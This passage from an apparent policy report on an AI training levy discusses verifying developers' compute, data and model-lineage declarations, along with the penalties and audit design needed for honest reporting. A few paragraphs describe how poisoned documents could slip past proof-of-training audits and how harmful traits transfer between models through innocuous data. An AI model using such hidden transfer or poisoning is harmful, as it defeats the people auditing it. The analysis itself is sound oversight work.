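The auditor runs the text through the model and measures how badly the model predicts each word, which is called the loss. A low loss alone is weak evidence that the model was trained on the text, because any model can easily predict a cliché. So the auditor compares the loss with that of reference models trained without the text. The auditor then repeats the test on texts that the developer certainly didn't use, and sets the cut-off so that the test wrongly flags only a small share of them.

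Researchers often summarise accuracy as the chance that the test ranks a random training text above a random unused one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. Duan, Suri, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried several tests on models of up to 12 billion parameters whose training data was public, and in most settings the tests barely beat guessing. Hayes, Shumailov, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained many reference models, which is expensive. Under realistic conditions their score stayed below 0.7, and results for individual texts were often unstable.

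Suppose a publisher submits 100,000 books, 10,000 of which the developer used for training. If the test catches 5% of the used books and wrongly flags 1% of the others, it flags 500 books correctly and 900 wrongly. Nearly two-thirds of the flags would be false, and the test would miss 95% of the books the developer used.

The test is weakest on the kind of training that large developers do, in which most documents appear only once among trillions of tokens. Near-copies can also mislead it, since a model may predict a news story well because it was trained on another newspaper's version. Duan and colleagues showed that some tests that appeared accurate had compared training data with newer texts left out of training, so they could succeed by detecting the difference in dates.

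Pooling many texts works better than testing them one at a time. In *LLM Dataset Inference*, Maini, Jia, Papernot and Dziedzic (2024) combined weak signals from hundreds of documents and correctly identified which collections in a large public dataset had been used for training, with no false positives. A newspaper could use this method to show that a developer had trained on its archive. It would need a set of similar articles that the developer could not have seen, such as unpublished drafts, and access to the model's word probabilities, which companies often withhold.

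If a model reproduces a page of a novel, that does not prove the novel was in its training data. Shen and colleagues cite experiments in which models completed passages word for word although the matching strings were not in their training data, because the models had pieced them together from similar text. Failure to reproduce a text does not prove that it was absent either, since a model can memorise a text without ever reproducing it. An inspector who searches the dataset itself for exact phrases will miss translations and paraphrases.

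All these tests start from a suspect text, so they can't show that a developer has declared everything. A publisher can test for the works in its catalogue. A regulator worried about dangerous biology could assemble a list of papers to test for, but it would probably do better to test the model for dangerous biological knowledge directly, since the model could have learned it from sources not on the list.

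### Proof of training data and inspection of the pipeline

A developer can do much more than an outsider to prove its declaration. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes protocols called proof of training data. These protocols build on proof of learning, in which an auditor repeats parts of a training run.

Besides fingerprints of the saved weights, the developer gives the auditor fingerprints of the code, the random settings and the training data in the exact order used. A model predicts data unusually well just after training on it, and the advantage fades, so the auditor checks whether each saved copy does best on the data that the developer declared for the interval just before it. If it doesn't, the developer may have skipped that data or used something else. The auditor repeats the training for the suspicious intervals and a few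 random ones.

In their experiments, which used language models far smaller than today's, the protocol caught every attack then known from research on proof of learning. But Fang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Proof-of-Learning Is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that a cheat could forge some proofs of learning with less computation than honest training takes, so a regulator should expect new attacks on these methods too.

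The protocol's main weakness is that it can miss small amounts of undeclared data. If Model D's developer added undeclared data to one of 1,000 intervals, an auditor who retrained 30 at random would have a 3% chance of picking that interval. If the developer spread 250 poisoned documents evenly over the run, each interval would contain at most one, and the effect on the weights would probably be indistinguishable from rounding differences between chips. The protocol is much better at confirming the bulk of a dataset, which determines the levy.

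The third option is to have an inspector examine the data pipeline, the software that collects, filters and mixes the data. The inspector can trace a batch from the training cluster back through each filter to the original download, and compare the volumes at each stage. To check a filter, the inspector can insert test documents about a banned subject and count how many get through. If 40 of 1,000 do, the filter misses about 4% of such documents, provided real ones resemble the test set.

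Random sampling works well for dividing royalties but is nearly useless for finding rare hazards. If Model D's data consists of 40 billion documents and 10,000 of them are dangerous, a random sample of 3,000 has less than a one in a thousand chance of containing a dangerous one. To find them, the inspector has to run a search or a classifier over the whole dataset.

Inspection also depends on the developer showing the inspector the right dataset. Fingerprints help because a developer that committed to its data during training can't show the inspector a cleaner version. Without them, an inspector who arrives a year later may find that the raw downloads are gone and only the filtered data remains.

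### Recording where a model came from

Lineage matters to a regulator because models can inherit faults that no one would spot in the data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le, Chua and colleagues made a model favour owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%, although the lists never mentioned owls. Harmful tendencies were passed on in the same way. Traits generally did not transfer when the two models came from different base models, so a regulator would need to know the lineage of both.

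A lineage record should distinguish at least four relations:

| Relation | What the developer did | What to record | Where traces remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune | Continued training from a parent's weights | Parent and version; added data and compute | In the weights, usually clearly |
| Merge | Combined the weights of several models | Every parent and its proportion | In the weights, more faintly for minor parents |
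| Distillation | Trained a student on a teacher's outputs | Teacher and version; volume and purpose of the outputs | Only in the student's behaviour |
| Shared data | Trained two models on the same dataset | Dataset and version | In similar errors, if at all |

In the simplest merge of two models, each weight in the new model is an average, *w* = *a* × *w*₁ + (1 − *a*) × *w*₂, where *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the parents' corresponding weights and *a* is the first parent's proportion. Merging this way takes no training data and almost no compute, so a levy on training would probably miss it. A regulator that found poisoned data in a dataset would want to know every model trained on it, even though sharing data doesn't make one model a descendant of another.

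The EU template covers some of this, since a developer must name any model on the EU market that it modified or used to generate synthetic data. It requires less for models that are not on the market. For Model B, the developer would have to provide "information" about the unreleased teacher, Model A, but it is unclear whether that includes the name. Model C is unreleased and would need no summary. The Commission also excludes AI models that developers use to clean or label data.

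In practice, developers disclose even less. OpenAI names GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as sources of GPT-6 Astra's synthetic data but does not name the other companies' models it used. GPT-5.6 is harder to trace further back because it has three versions, Luna, Sol and Terra, and only Luna has a summary on the AI Accountability Lab's list. Anthropic should have named the models behind Claude Opus 5's synthetic data but gave only types, such as "large language models".

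A levy return could improve on this with little extra work. The collector would give every declared model a number when its training began, whether or not the developer planned to release it, and later returns would cite that number. For example, Model B's return could list Model A as its teacher, distillation as the relation, and 80% as the share of B's training tokens that came from A. If someone found a backdoor in A, the regulator could search the returns for A's number and find B the same day.

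### Detecting an undeclared parent

If a developer omits a parent model from its declaration, an auditor who has both models' weights can often identify the parent by comparing them. Models trained separately start from unrelated random weights, while a fine-tuned model keeps much of the arrangement of its parent's weights.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test for whether two models are related. A network's internal units have no natural order, so an auditor can shuffle one model's units without changing what the model does. If the two models are unrelated, the original order should match the other model no better than a shuffled order does, and the chance of it beating all of 999 shuffles is one in a thousand. The test correctly identified every related pair among 210 pairs of openly available models, including pairs in which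 one model had a lot of further training.

A developer that wanted to hide the link could defeat this simple version by shuffling the units before releasing the model. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test that first matches the corresponding units in the two models. This test still worked after shuffling, changes of architecture and the retraining of individual layers from scratch, but unlike the first, it does not give an exact probability of error.

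Companies seldom give outsiders their weights, so other researchers compare models' outputs. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) tested whether one model was derived from another by giving both the same prompts and checking whether they chose the same next word more often than unrelated models did. Across more than 600 models of up to 4 billion parameters, the method found 80–90% of the real links, and 5–10% of the links it reported were false. Nobody had made a special effort to hide the links in these tests.

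*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of whether one model descends from another, based on the order in which the parent was trained on its data. Models memorize later documents a little better than earlier ones, and their descendants inherit the pattern. In tests on more than 40 fine-tuned models of 1 to 12 billion parameters, the odds of a chance match were below one in a hundred million in all but six cases. The auditor needs the parent's training order, so a registry could require developers to deposit a fingerprint of that order when they file a return, which would make the test available years later.

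All of these methods work best on models that inherited weights. A distilled student starts from its own random weights, so comparing them with the teacher's will normally find no link. The most promising test for distillation requires the teacher's developer to build a faint statistical pattern, called a watermark, into everything the teacher writes, before any student is trained on it. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, detected the pattern in a student when only 5% of its training text carried it, with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false alarm.

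That result depends on having a watermarked teacher and good access to the student. The student's developer could have another model rewrite the teacher's text before training, which would weaken the watermark. Without a watermark, the evidence is usually ambiguous. If a model's output identifies it as ChatGPT, the developer may have trained it on ChatGPT's outputs directly, or the training data may have included ChatGPT conversations that people posted online.

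### The dispute over Chinese distillation

That ambiguity now matters to governments. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. An unnamed American official said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have been catching up, but two people who know the Chinese developers' work said it was only one of several.

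Developers everywhere use distillation, which is not in itself illegal. OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its models' output to build competing models, and Anthropic's terms have a similar restriction. Shen and colleagues note that such terms may be hard to enforce, partly because it is unclear whether anyone holds copyright in a model's output. Without a copyright owner to pay, a collecting society might have no reason to ask about the output.

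Even if every country had a levy and every return had a line for teacher models, the student model's developer would be the one filling it in, and a company that had broken another's terms to get the teacher's outputs would be unlikely to report it. Most of the accused companies are also beyond the reach of American or European auditors. DeepSeek has published an EU summary for its V4 model, which the AI Accountability Lab graded D+ for both transparency and usefulness. The lab lists no summaries from Moonshot or Alibaba.

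The American companies' own logs are better evidence. They show which accounts sent unusually many requests and what the models answered. But a company that resells access or runs a busy app may also send millions of requests, and the logs don't show what a customer did with the answers. To find out, an investigator would have to match the answers to the student model's training data, which is on a server in China.

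Even a complete declaration would not settle how much distillation helped, which is the main disagreement. If a developer declared that 2% of a model's training tokens came from Claude, the model might have learned most of its reasoning from those tokens, or almost nothing. Finding out would require retraining the model without them and comparing the two versions, which would cost millions of dollars for a leading model.

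## Setting rates, audits and penalties so that honest reporting pays

Auditors can test what a developer declares about compute, data and lineage, but no test catches every false declaration. A developer tempted to leave a run off its return will compare the levy it would save with what it would pay if an auditor found out. Legislators can change that comparison by adjusting the levy rate, audits and penalties, and by rewarding honest declarations.

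### When hiding a run pays

Economists have modelled tax evasion this way since Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo published *Income Tax Evasion* in 1972. Let *L* be the levy on whatever the developer hides, *p* the probability that someone finds it, and *m* the penalty as a multiple of the levy. A developer that declares everything pays *L*. A developer that hides pays nothing if it gets away with it and *L* + *mL* if it doesn't, so its average cost is

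*p* × (1 + *m*) × *L*.

Hiding is cheaper whenever *p*(1 + *m*) is less than 1.

Suppose a developer owes €20 million and hides 30% of it, or €6 million. If the penalty equals the hidden levy (*m* = 1), a developer who is caught owes €12 million. With a 20% chance of detection (*p* = 0.2), the expected cost is €2.4 million, so hiding saves €3.6 million on average. To remove that gain, legislators would have to raise the chance of detection to 50% or the penalty to four times the hidden levy.

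Most of the royalty rules described earlier fall well short of this.

| Rule | What the payer owes if caught | *m* | Detection needed for honesty to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoundExchange audit | The shortfall plus interest | 0 | 100% |
| German device levy, after a missing or wrong import report | Double the normal rate | 1 | 50% |
| American law on unpaid contributions to the MLC's costs | Three times the unpaid share | 2 | 33% |
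| Hypothetical training levy | Five times the levy | 4 | 20% |

Interest only makes up for the delay, so it doesn't count as a penalty here. Having to pay for the audit adds only a little to the penalty when the levy runs to tens of millions.

*p* depends on the chance of an audit and the chance that the audit finds anything. The chance of an audit is easy to raise, because there are few large developers and the collector could audit all of them every year. An audit costing €400,000 would use 2% of a €20 million levy. The chance of finding something depends on what the developer hid. An auditor with good job logs will probably notice if the developer declared 30% utilisation when the true figure was 40%, but may never learn of a run on chips that another company rented abroad.

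If the penalty is the same for omitting a training run as for understating one, a developer that wants to cheat will omit the whole run, which is also worse for a safety regulator. The law should therefore punish omission more heavily. The penalty, on top of the levy owed, has to be a quarter of the levy to deter cheating if the chance of detection is 80%, and nine times the levy if the chance is 10%.

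Courts may be reluctant to impose such multiples, and they would be unfair in a dispute like Music Choice's, where a judge found the definition itself ambiguous. A sensible exception would charge a developer only the levy and interest if it listed a run, explained why it thought the run was exempt, and turned out to be wrong. American tax law has a similar exception for some penalties. The regulator would learn about the run whether or not the developer owed the levy.

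The model leaves out some reasons for honesty, such as a company officer's reluctance to sign a false return. It also leaves out reasons for hiding a run that are unrelated to the levy.

### Comparison with a free register

A free register would remove the levy, but an entry in it might still bring safety tests, questions from officials and a risk that rivals would learn something. Let *B* be what a developer gains by avoiding all this, and *F* the fine for a false entry. In a free register, hiding pays when the chance of detection is below *B*/*F*. With a levy, it pays when the chance is below

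(*B* + *L*) / (*F* + (1 + *m*) × *L*).

If *B* is €3 million and *F* is €10 million, a free register needs a 30% chance of detection to keep the developer honest. Adding the €6 million levy raises the required chance to 41% if the penalty equals the levy, but lowers it to 22.5% if the penalty is four times the levy. For a given amount of auditing, the levy makes reports more truthful only if 1/(1 + *m*) is smaller than *B*/*F*, and weak penalties make them less truthful than under a free register.

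The extra audits that a levy pays for could offset the temptation it creates. With the lower penalty in this example, they would have to raise detection from 30% to 41% to do so.

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011), by Henrik Kleven and colleagues, studied more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers, half of whom the tax authority had randomly selected for a thorough audit. Higher tax rates led people to hide more of the income that only they reported, but the effect was small. The taxpayers were individuals, not companies with tax departments, so the result may not carry over to AI developers. It does suggest that cutting the levy rate would improve honesty less than one might expect.

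### The licence as a shield

A levy can come with a statutory licence that protects the developer from copyright claims. If the licence covers only declared runs, a developer that hides one loses that protection. Suppose the hidden run in the earlier example exposes the developer to €100 million in infringement claims. If the auditor finds it, the developer pays €112 million instead of €12 million. The expected cost of hiding the run rises from €2.4 million to €22.4 million, compared with €6 million for declaring it.

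Smaller or less certain claims could have the same effect. With the other figures unchanged, the developer breaks even at €18 million of exposure, or at an 18% chance of losing a €100 million claim. The $1.5 billion settlement in Bartz v. Anthropic suggests that these numbers are plausible.

However, rightsholders can't sue over a training run they don't know about. Confidentiality rules like SoundExchange's might keep the auditor's findings from them, so the law would have to require the collector to notify rightsholders when an audit found an undeclared run.

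The law also has to specify how a false return affects the licence. Otherwise, a developer that declares a run but reports only half its compute might still be licensed for all of it. In its *Comments on Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright*, the Cyril Shroff Centre for AI, Law and Regulation at Jindal Global Law School criticises India's plan for leaving this open. The centre asks whether a developer that made a false disclosure would lose the licence, whether the developer could still plead fair dealing (India's limited exception for uses such as research), and whether courts or independent auditors could check its declarations.

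Under one workable rule, the licence would lapse for any run the developer omits or seriously understates, unless the developer corrects the return before receiving notice of an audit. Without that exception, a developer that had hidden a run would have a strong reason to keep hiding it.

India's plan would also license past training, which would give developers a strong reason to declare old models. The centre objects that this would clear developers who had trained on pirated books, because the duty to obtain works lawfully would apply only to future training.

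### Where the courts stand

The shield has value only if training without a licence is unlawful. As the centre points out, nobody can force a company that isn't infringing copyright to comply with a statutory licence. Courts in the main jurisdictions have not settled whether unlicensed training is infringement.

The first American appeals court to consider whether AI training can be fair use ruled for the copyright owner, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Ross Intelligence had trained a rival legal search tool on Westlaw's headnotes, which are editors' summaries of points in court opinions. The court called this "minimally transformative at best", as TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) reports, but also described the dispute as "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Authors Alliance's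 *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the decision of 29 September 2026 does a disservice to fair use. The ruling helps owners whose work competes directly with the trained product, but a judge could easily find that the case of a general chatbot trained on millions of novels is different.

That larger question is before Judge Sidney Stein in New York, who is hearing about a dozen combined cases against OpenAI and Microsoft. Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, reports that the parties asked Stein in September to decide it without a trial, and that he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders on 6 November. The publishers are suing over 10.8 million works, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. If all of them qualified for the statutory minimum of $750, the damages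 would be about $8 billion. The US government supports OpenAI's fair use argument, and a ruling for OpenAI would remove most of the shield's value in that court.

The first case on generative AI to reach the EU Court of Justice may not settle whether the EU's exception for text and data mining covers training. Like Company, a Hungarian web publisher, sued Google over its Gemini chatbot. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court, recommended on 3 November that it refuse to answer the two questions about training, according to CJEU's *Abogado General Szpunar* (2026). One of his reasons was that nothing showed Google had trained Gemini on the company's articles. He discusses training anyway in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), but warns that some of his views on it are provisional. If the Court follows his advice, developers and publishers will have to wait for another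 case to get an answer.

The Delhi High Court's provisional ruling in July went against rightsholders, though Thyagarajan notes that it doesn't rule out requiring licences. ANI, the news agency that lost, has appealed, arguing that Indian law has no broad "fair use" doctrine, only specific exceptions that don't allow commercial exploitation at scale. The court listed the next hearing for 5 December, according to Business Standard's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling* (2026). Japan has had a broad exception for data analysis since 2019, so a licence to train would be worth little there.

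Even if courts side with rightsholders, the shield gives developers little reason to report some of the runs a safety regulator most wants to see. Model B was trained largely on Model A's outputs, and Model C came from reinforcement learning. Neither run needed many new copies of books, so hiding them would add little to the developer's copyright risk. For these runs, the penalties have to be strong enough to deter hiding without the shield.

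### Splitting, relabelling and keeping models internal

Developers can also reduce what they owe by arranging or describing their training differently. Some of this would be lawful under a badly drafted statute.

A developer can avoid the levy by splitting up a training run if runs below some size are exempt. Model D's pre-training took 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the levy would be $19.2 million at the earlier illustrative rate of $200,000 per 10²⁴ FLOP. If runs under 10²⁵ FLOP were exempt, the developer could save the weights at regular intervals, report the training as ten separate runs of 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and owe nothing. An auditor would see ten consecutive jobs on the same cluster, each starting from the weights the last one produced, and could prove the connection with fingerprints of the saved weights.

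The best remedy is to set the exemption per company per year instead of per run. If a corporate group's first 10²⁵ FLOP each year were exempt, the developer would owe $17.2 million however it divided the work. A safety regulator should also add up compute along the chain of parent models. That total has to include every parent of a merged model, since a developer could otherwise train several small models and average their weights.

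Research is harder to deal with because there are good reasons to exempt it. Javanshir and colleagues set their thresholds so that the Southampton levy would not constrain research, experiments or non-commercial use. A developer could exploit such an exemption by training Model D in its research division and later moving the weights to the product team. In the chip-hour accounts, the 67 million hours would appear under "experiments", raising that total by a third. A single job using 20,000 chips for 139 days would also be unusually large for an experiment, so an auditor should start by sorting the jobs by size.

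Legislators could handle this by deferring the charge. A developer would report a research run on its return when the run began but pay nothing then. If a product later used the run's weights or outputs, the developer would owe the full levy with interest. It would therefore gain nothing by mislabelling a commercial run as research unless it also hid the link to the product.

A similar problem arises under the Southampton trigger if a developer calls a run "fine-tuning", because the trigger depends on whether training "materially improves" a model. A developer could report that six months of reinforcement learning made no material difference. An auditor could show otherwise by comparing test scores from before and after the training, but only if able to run the tests on both versions. A safer rule would require a return for every run above a small fixed size and have the collector decide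 materiality when calculating the bill.

A company that keeps a model internal may avoid a charge that depends on sales without misreporting anything. The clearest sign of a hidden model would be a product much better than its declared data and compute can explain, because it may have learned from an undeclared teacher model. Heavy internal traffic to a model missing from the company's returns would be more direct evidence. The remedy suggested earlier was to make companies that sell AI in a country file returns for their internal models too. If the levy on an internal model is zero until it contributes to a product, the developer saves no royalty by hiding it. The developer may still want secrecy, so the fine for a missing entry has to be a fixed sum or a share of turnover, because a multiple of a zero levy would be zero.

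### Training abroad and selling at home

Copyright law is territorial, so the most obvious way to avoid a levy that depends on it is to train abroad. The Cyril Shroff Centre for AI, Law and Regulation argues that India's plan would fail for this reason. The copying happens on the developer's servers during training. If those servers are outside India, neither training the model nor later offering it to Indian users infringes Indian copyright. The licence, and the duty to pay for it, would apply only to companies that trained in India. Unless other large countries adopted rules at least as strict, developers would train elsewhere and keep selling in India.

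In 2025, Getty Images dropped the training part of its British case against Stability AI, which makes an image generator, because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK.

The EU's AI Act tries to get around the problem with a recital implying that anyone selling a general-purpose model in the EU must respect EU copyright rules, even if all the training happened elsewhere. According to MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025), the copyright scholar João Pedro Quintais thinks this creates more confusion than clarity, because training is normally subject only to the law of the place where it happens.

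Javanshir and colleagues offer an answer to the same objection, though they weren't responding to the Indian debate. Their levy is a condition of selling in the UK, wherever the training took place. A company that refused to pay could face civil penalties, exclusion from government contracts and restrictions on the platforms that carry its product. They compare this with competition and data protection laws, which already apply to foreign companies that do business in a country.

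This largely works for payment, as long as the statute charges for market access and doesn't present the charge as the price of a copyright licence. But the shield against copyright claims then offers nothing to a developer that trained abroad and never infringed British copyright, so only the penalties give it a reason to declare the run.

The charge also has to be low enough that developers stay in the country. Suppose a developer has €20 billion in worldwide sales, including €1 billion in the country with the levy, where it makes a profit of €250 million. A 2% levy on local sales would cost it €20 million, and it would stay. The same rate on worldwide sales, as in India's design, would cost €400 million, which is more than its local profit, so it would do better to leave. The centre objects to the worldwide base partly because it falls hardest on companies with a small presence in India.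 A large market such as the EU could charge more before developers left, but a smaller country has to keep its rate low or act with others.

Market access is less effective for checking the figures, because a British auditor has no right to enter a data centre in Texas. The law could require developers to hand over foreign job logs and cloud bills as a condition of sale, but the auditor might have to trust copies. The British subsidiary's accounts would help identify which company should have filed the return, because a subsidiary that sells a model trained abroad probably pays a foreign affiliate for the right to use it.

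Models with freely downloadable weights are another gap. A British company can build a large service on one without a contract with the developer. Javanshir and colleagues would charge large deployers as well as developers, so the company would owe the part of the levy based on output. But it has no records of how the model was trained, and the developer, which sells nothing in Britain, has no reason to supply them.

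### Fees that don't rise with compute

The simplest way to keep compute reports honest is to make sure no money depends on them. If each developer pays a flat filing fee of, say, €50,000, it saves nothing by understating a run or leaving one out. A fee per run would give developers a small reason to omit runs, but none to understate their compute. With the flat fee, ten developers would pay only €500,000 in total, which might cover a basic register but wouldn't compensate authors.

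Fixed bands remove the incentive to understate compute slightly, except just above a boundary. If every run between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP costs €5 million and every larger one €20 million, a developer at 5 × 10²⁵ gains nothing by slightly understating its figure. A developer at 1.1 × 10²⁶ can save €15 million by understating by a tenth, so the auditor should concentrate on returns just below a boundary. A levy boundary may also be a threshold in safety law, and legislators should avoid setting both at the same number.

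A charge on revenue does not reward developers for underreporting compute. They would be tempted to underreport revenue instead, which royalty auditors have more experience checking. A developer could pay creators through this charge and pay a flat fee to file its training returns. Rightsholders would then have no reason to check the compute figure, so someone else would have to.

### Reports from cloud providers and staff

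Tax research suggests that reporting is more accurate when it comes from a third party. The US Internal Revenue Service estimated that for 2014 to 2016 Americans misreported only about 1% of income when someone else, usually an employer, reported it and withheld the tax. For income with little or no outside reporting, the figure was 55%. Kleven and colleagues found the same pattern in Denmark, where evasion was close to zero for income reported by third parties and substantial for the rest. Letters threatening an audit led people to declare more of the income that only they reported, but had no effect on income that others had already reported.

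A cloud provider could report each large customer's chip-hours directly to the collector, as an employer reports wages. It would report 67 million chip-hours for Model D, so the developer could no longer claim to have used 50 million. Auditors could then spend their time on companies that own their data centres.

Evidence from companies is less encouraging. In *Dodging the Taxman* (2017), Paul Carrillo, Dina Pomeranz and Monica Singhal studied Ecuadorian firms that had declared less revenue than other records implied. When the tax authority told the firms about the gap, those that amended their returns declared more revenue, but for every extra dollar they also declared 96 cents more in costs, which nobody else was reporting.

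A developer could do much the same by accepting the provider's total and declaring that most of the hours went to serving customers. To make that harder, the provider should also report how many chips the developer linked together and for how long, since a large training run uses thousands of chips for weeks. This would only indicate what the developer was doing, and it would be less reliable where the provider has invested in the developer or where they are the same company, as with Google. In those cases the outside reports would have to come from chip sellers and electricity suppliers.

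Employees know what the chips were for. Suppose 50 people know about a hidden run and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is about 39%. Combined with the auditor's 20%, this raises the total chance of detection to about 52%. Hiding the €6 million then has an expected cost of €6.2 million, so honest reporting is slightly cheaper, even without the licence or a higher penalty. In reality the chances aren't independent, because colleagues have similar loyalties and often own shares in the company.

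A reward can offset some of that. The Internal Revenue Service pays informants 15–30% of what it collects in large cases, which would be €1.8 million to €3.6 million on a recovery of €12 million. California's frontier AI law protects employees who report catastrophic risks but offers them no reward. A levy would raise money for rewards, whereas a free register could fund them only from fines. The statute should also reward reports of runs on which no levy was due. Otherwise an employee who knew about Model C would have less reason to come forward than one who knew about an understated music model.

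### A presumption when records are missing

Publishers want a presumption of use because they can't prove what a developer trained on when the developer has the records, as Like Company's difficulty in Luxembourg shows. The European Parliament has asked for such a presumption against developers that fail to meet their transparency duties, and Jensen (2026), in *Copyright enforcement in the artificial intelligence environment*, proposes that Council of Europe member states adopt a similar rule. Under such a rule, keeping poor records would no longer help a developer.

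The presumption has value only if using the works has a consequence. In a country where developers can lawfully train on a book without paying, proving that they used it achieves nothing. Where a levy applies regardless of copyright, the law could use the same technique for compute by treating any chip-hours that a developer can't account for as training and charging for them. In the earlier example, 20 million unexplained hours could have produced 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the developer would owe $5.8 million unless it could prove otherwise from its logs. The auditor would only have to find the gap in the hours, which is much easier than finding the training run.

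That might be enough for a collecting society, but a safety regulator would still not know what the chips had been doing. A developer with a secret worth more than $5.8 million could pay to keep it. The law would therefore have to let an inspector demand the logs and question the engineers even after the developer had paid.

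## Passing levy returns to a safety regulator

Even if the developer of Model D files accurate returns and an auditor confirms the model's compute, data and lineage, a safety regulator can use the returns only if the law lets the collecting society share them. The returns must also arrive before the regulator makes its decisions, and someone must check the safety information that a royalty auditor would ignore.

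### Confidentiality, trade secrets and tax secrecy

Collecting societies usually promise secrecy in return for access to a company's records. The federal rules for SoundExchange let it use confidential information only for collecting and distributing royalties and for directly related work. Under a rule like that, a society couldn't warn a regulator about a dangerous model its auditor had noticed. Legislators can fix this by naming the regulator as a permitted recipient and overriding any stricter clause in a private licence.

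Trade-secret law protects information that is valuable because competitors don't have it, provided the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A developer's compute and data mix could qualify. Giving them to an official in confidence doesn't normally end the protection, and the EU's trade secrets directive doesn't override laws that require companies to disclose secrets to public authorities.

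The greater risk lies in how officials later use the information. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a US Supreme Court case, concerned test data that a pesticide maker had given to the Environmental Protection Agency. The Court held that disclosing the data could amount to taking the company's property, for which the government would have to pay, if the law guaranteed confidentiality when the company filed the data, but not if the law already set out how officials might use it. A levy law should therefore state, before developers file their first returns, that the returns will be shared with the safety regulator.

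Stricter rules apply if the tax authority collects the levy. Under the US tax code, an official who wilfully discloses a return without authority can go to prison for up to five years. One exception lets the Internal Revenue Service warn law enforcement agencies of an imminent danger of death or physical injury. The start of a large training run would not meet that test. British tax officials have a similar duty of secrecy, so either country's legislature would have to write an exception for the safety regulator.

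Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, request only the data they strictly need, keep it secure, and delete it once it has served its purpose. A collecting society doesn't apply the Act, so Article 78 wouldn't protect the returns in its files. But it would make it hard for the Commission to give the society a compute figure that a developer had already reported. The duty to delete is also a problem for lineage records, which may become useful only when someone finds a fault in an old model, so a levy law should set its own retention period.

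Other European laws restrict reuse more directly. Data protection law limits the reuse of personal data, which affects only a few fields in a return, such as the name of the officer who signs it. In competition cases, the Commission can use company information only for the purpose for which it was collected. If legislators copied that rule into a levy, a return filed to calculate royalties could not support a safety order. They can avoid this by listing both purposes in the statute, along with the decisions that each recipient may base on the data.

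### The National Firearms Act and self-incrimination

The United States has run a register based on a tax since 1934. The National Firearms Act imposed a $200 tax, worth roughly $5,000 today, on making or transferring weapons associated with gangsters, such as machine guns, sawn-off shotguns and silencers. Congress wanted to discourage the trade more than to raise money. To help enforce the tax, it set up a central register, which under the U.S. Code must identify each weapon, the date of registration and the person entitled to have it.

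In the 1960s, prosecutors in Texas charged a man named Haynes with possessing an unregistered firearm. He argued that registering it would have meant incriminating himself. People who had acquired a weapon in compliance with the National Firearms Act didn't have to register it again, so the duty fell mainly on people who had broken the law. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Haynes in *Haynes v. United States* (1968), holding that the constitutional privilege against self-incrimination is a full defence to a charge of failing to register a weapon or of possessing an unregistered one.

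The government had suggested that the courts leave the register in place but restrict how officials used it. The U.S. Supreme Court declined, noting that Congress had required tax offices to give prosecutors, on request, a list of those who paid the Act's separate tax on gun businesses. On the same day, the Court allowed a similar defence against charges under a federal tax on gambling. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which now runs the register, writes in its *National Firearms Act* that Haynes made the 1934 law "virtually unenforceable".

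Congress fixed the Act that October. It put the duty to register on makers, importers and sellers, so that people who already held a weapon illegally no longer had to report themselves. It also restricted the use of the register. Under the U.S. Code's *Restrictive use of information* section, prosecutors can't use a person's filing as evidence against that person for a crime committed before or at the time of filing. The protection doesn't cover companies, and the U.S. Code makes an exception for false information. A transitional rule, printed in the U.S. Code (2011), gave people 30 days to register weapons they already had, with similar protection. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the revised Act in *United States v. Freed* (1971).

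An AI company couldn't rely on *Haynes*, because American companies have no privilege against self-incrimination. European companies have a limited one. Under *Orkem v Commission* (1989), the European Commission can demand facts and documents in a competition case but can't make a company admit that it broke the law. To be safe, a levy form should require developers to state where and when they obtained the books in their training data, but not whether they obtained them illegally.

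Congress's fix is still a useful model. A developer will be reluctant to tell a safety regulator where its data came from if publishers can use the answer in court. Legislators could keep the safety part of a return out of copyright cases unless the developer lied in it. That protection should cover only the return itself. The firearms law bars both direct and indirect use of the information, and a rule that broad could let a developer keep authors from using its download logs in copyright cases by attaching them to a return.

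### What happened when the tax fell to zero

In July 2025, Congress abolished the tax on making and transferring silencers, short-barrelled rifles and shotguns, and a miscellaneous group of mostly concealable weapons, effective 1 January 2026. It kept the requirement to register them. Gun owners, manufacturers and 15 states sued, arguing that requiring registration of these weapons no longer had a constitutional basis.

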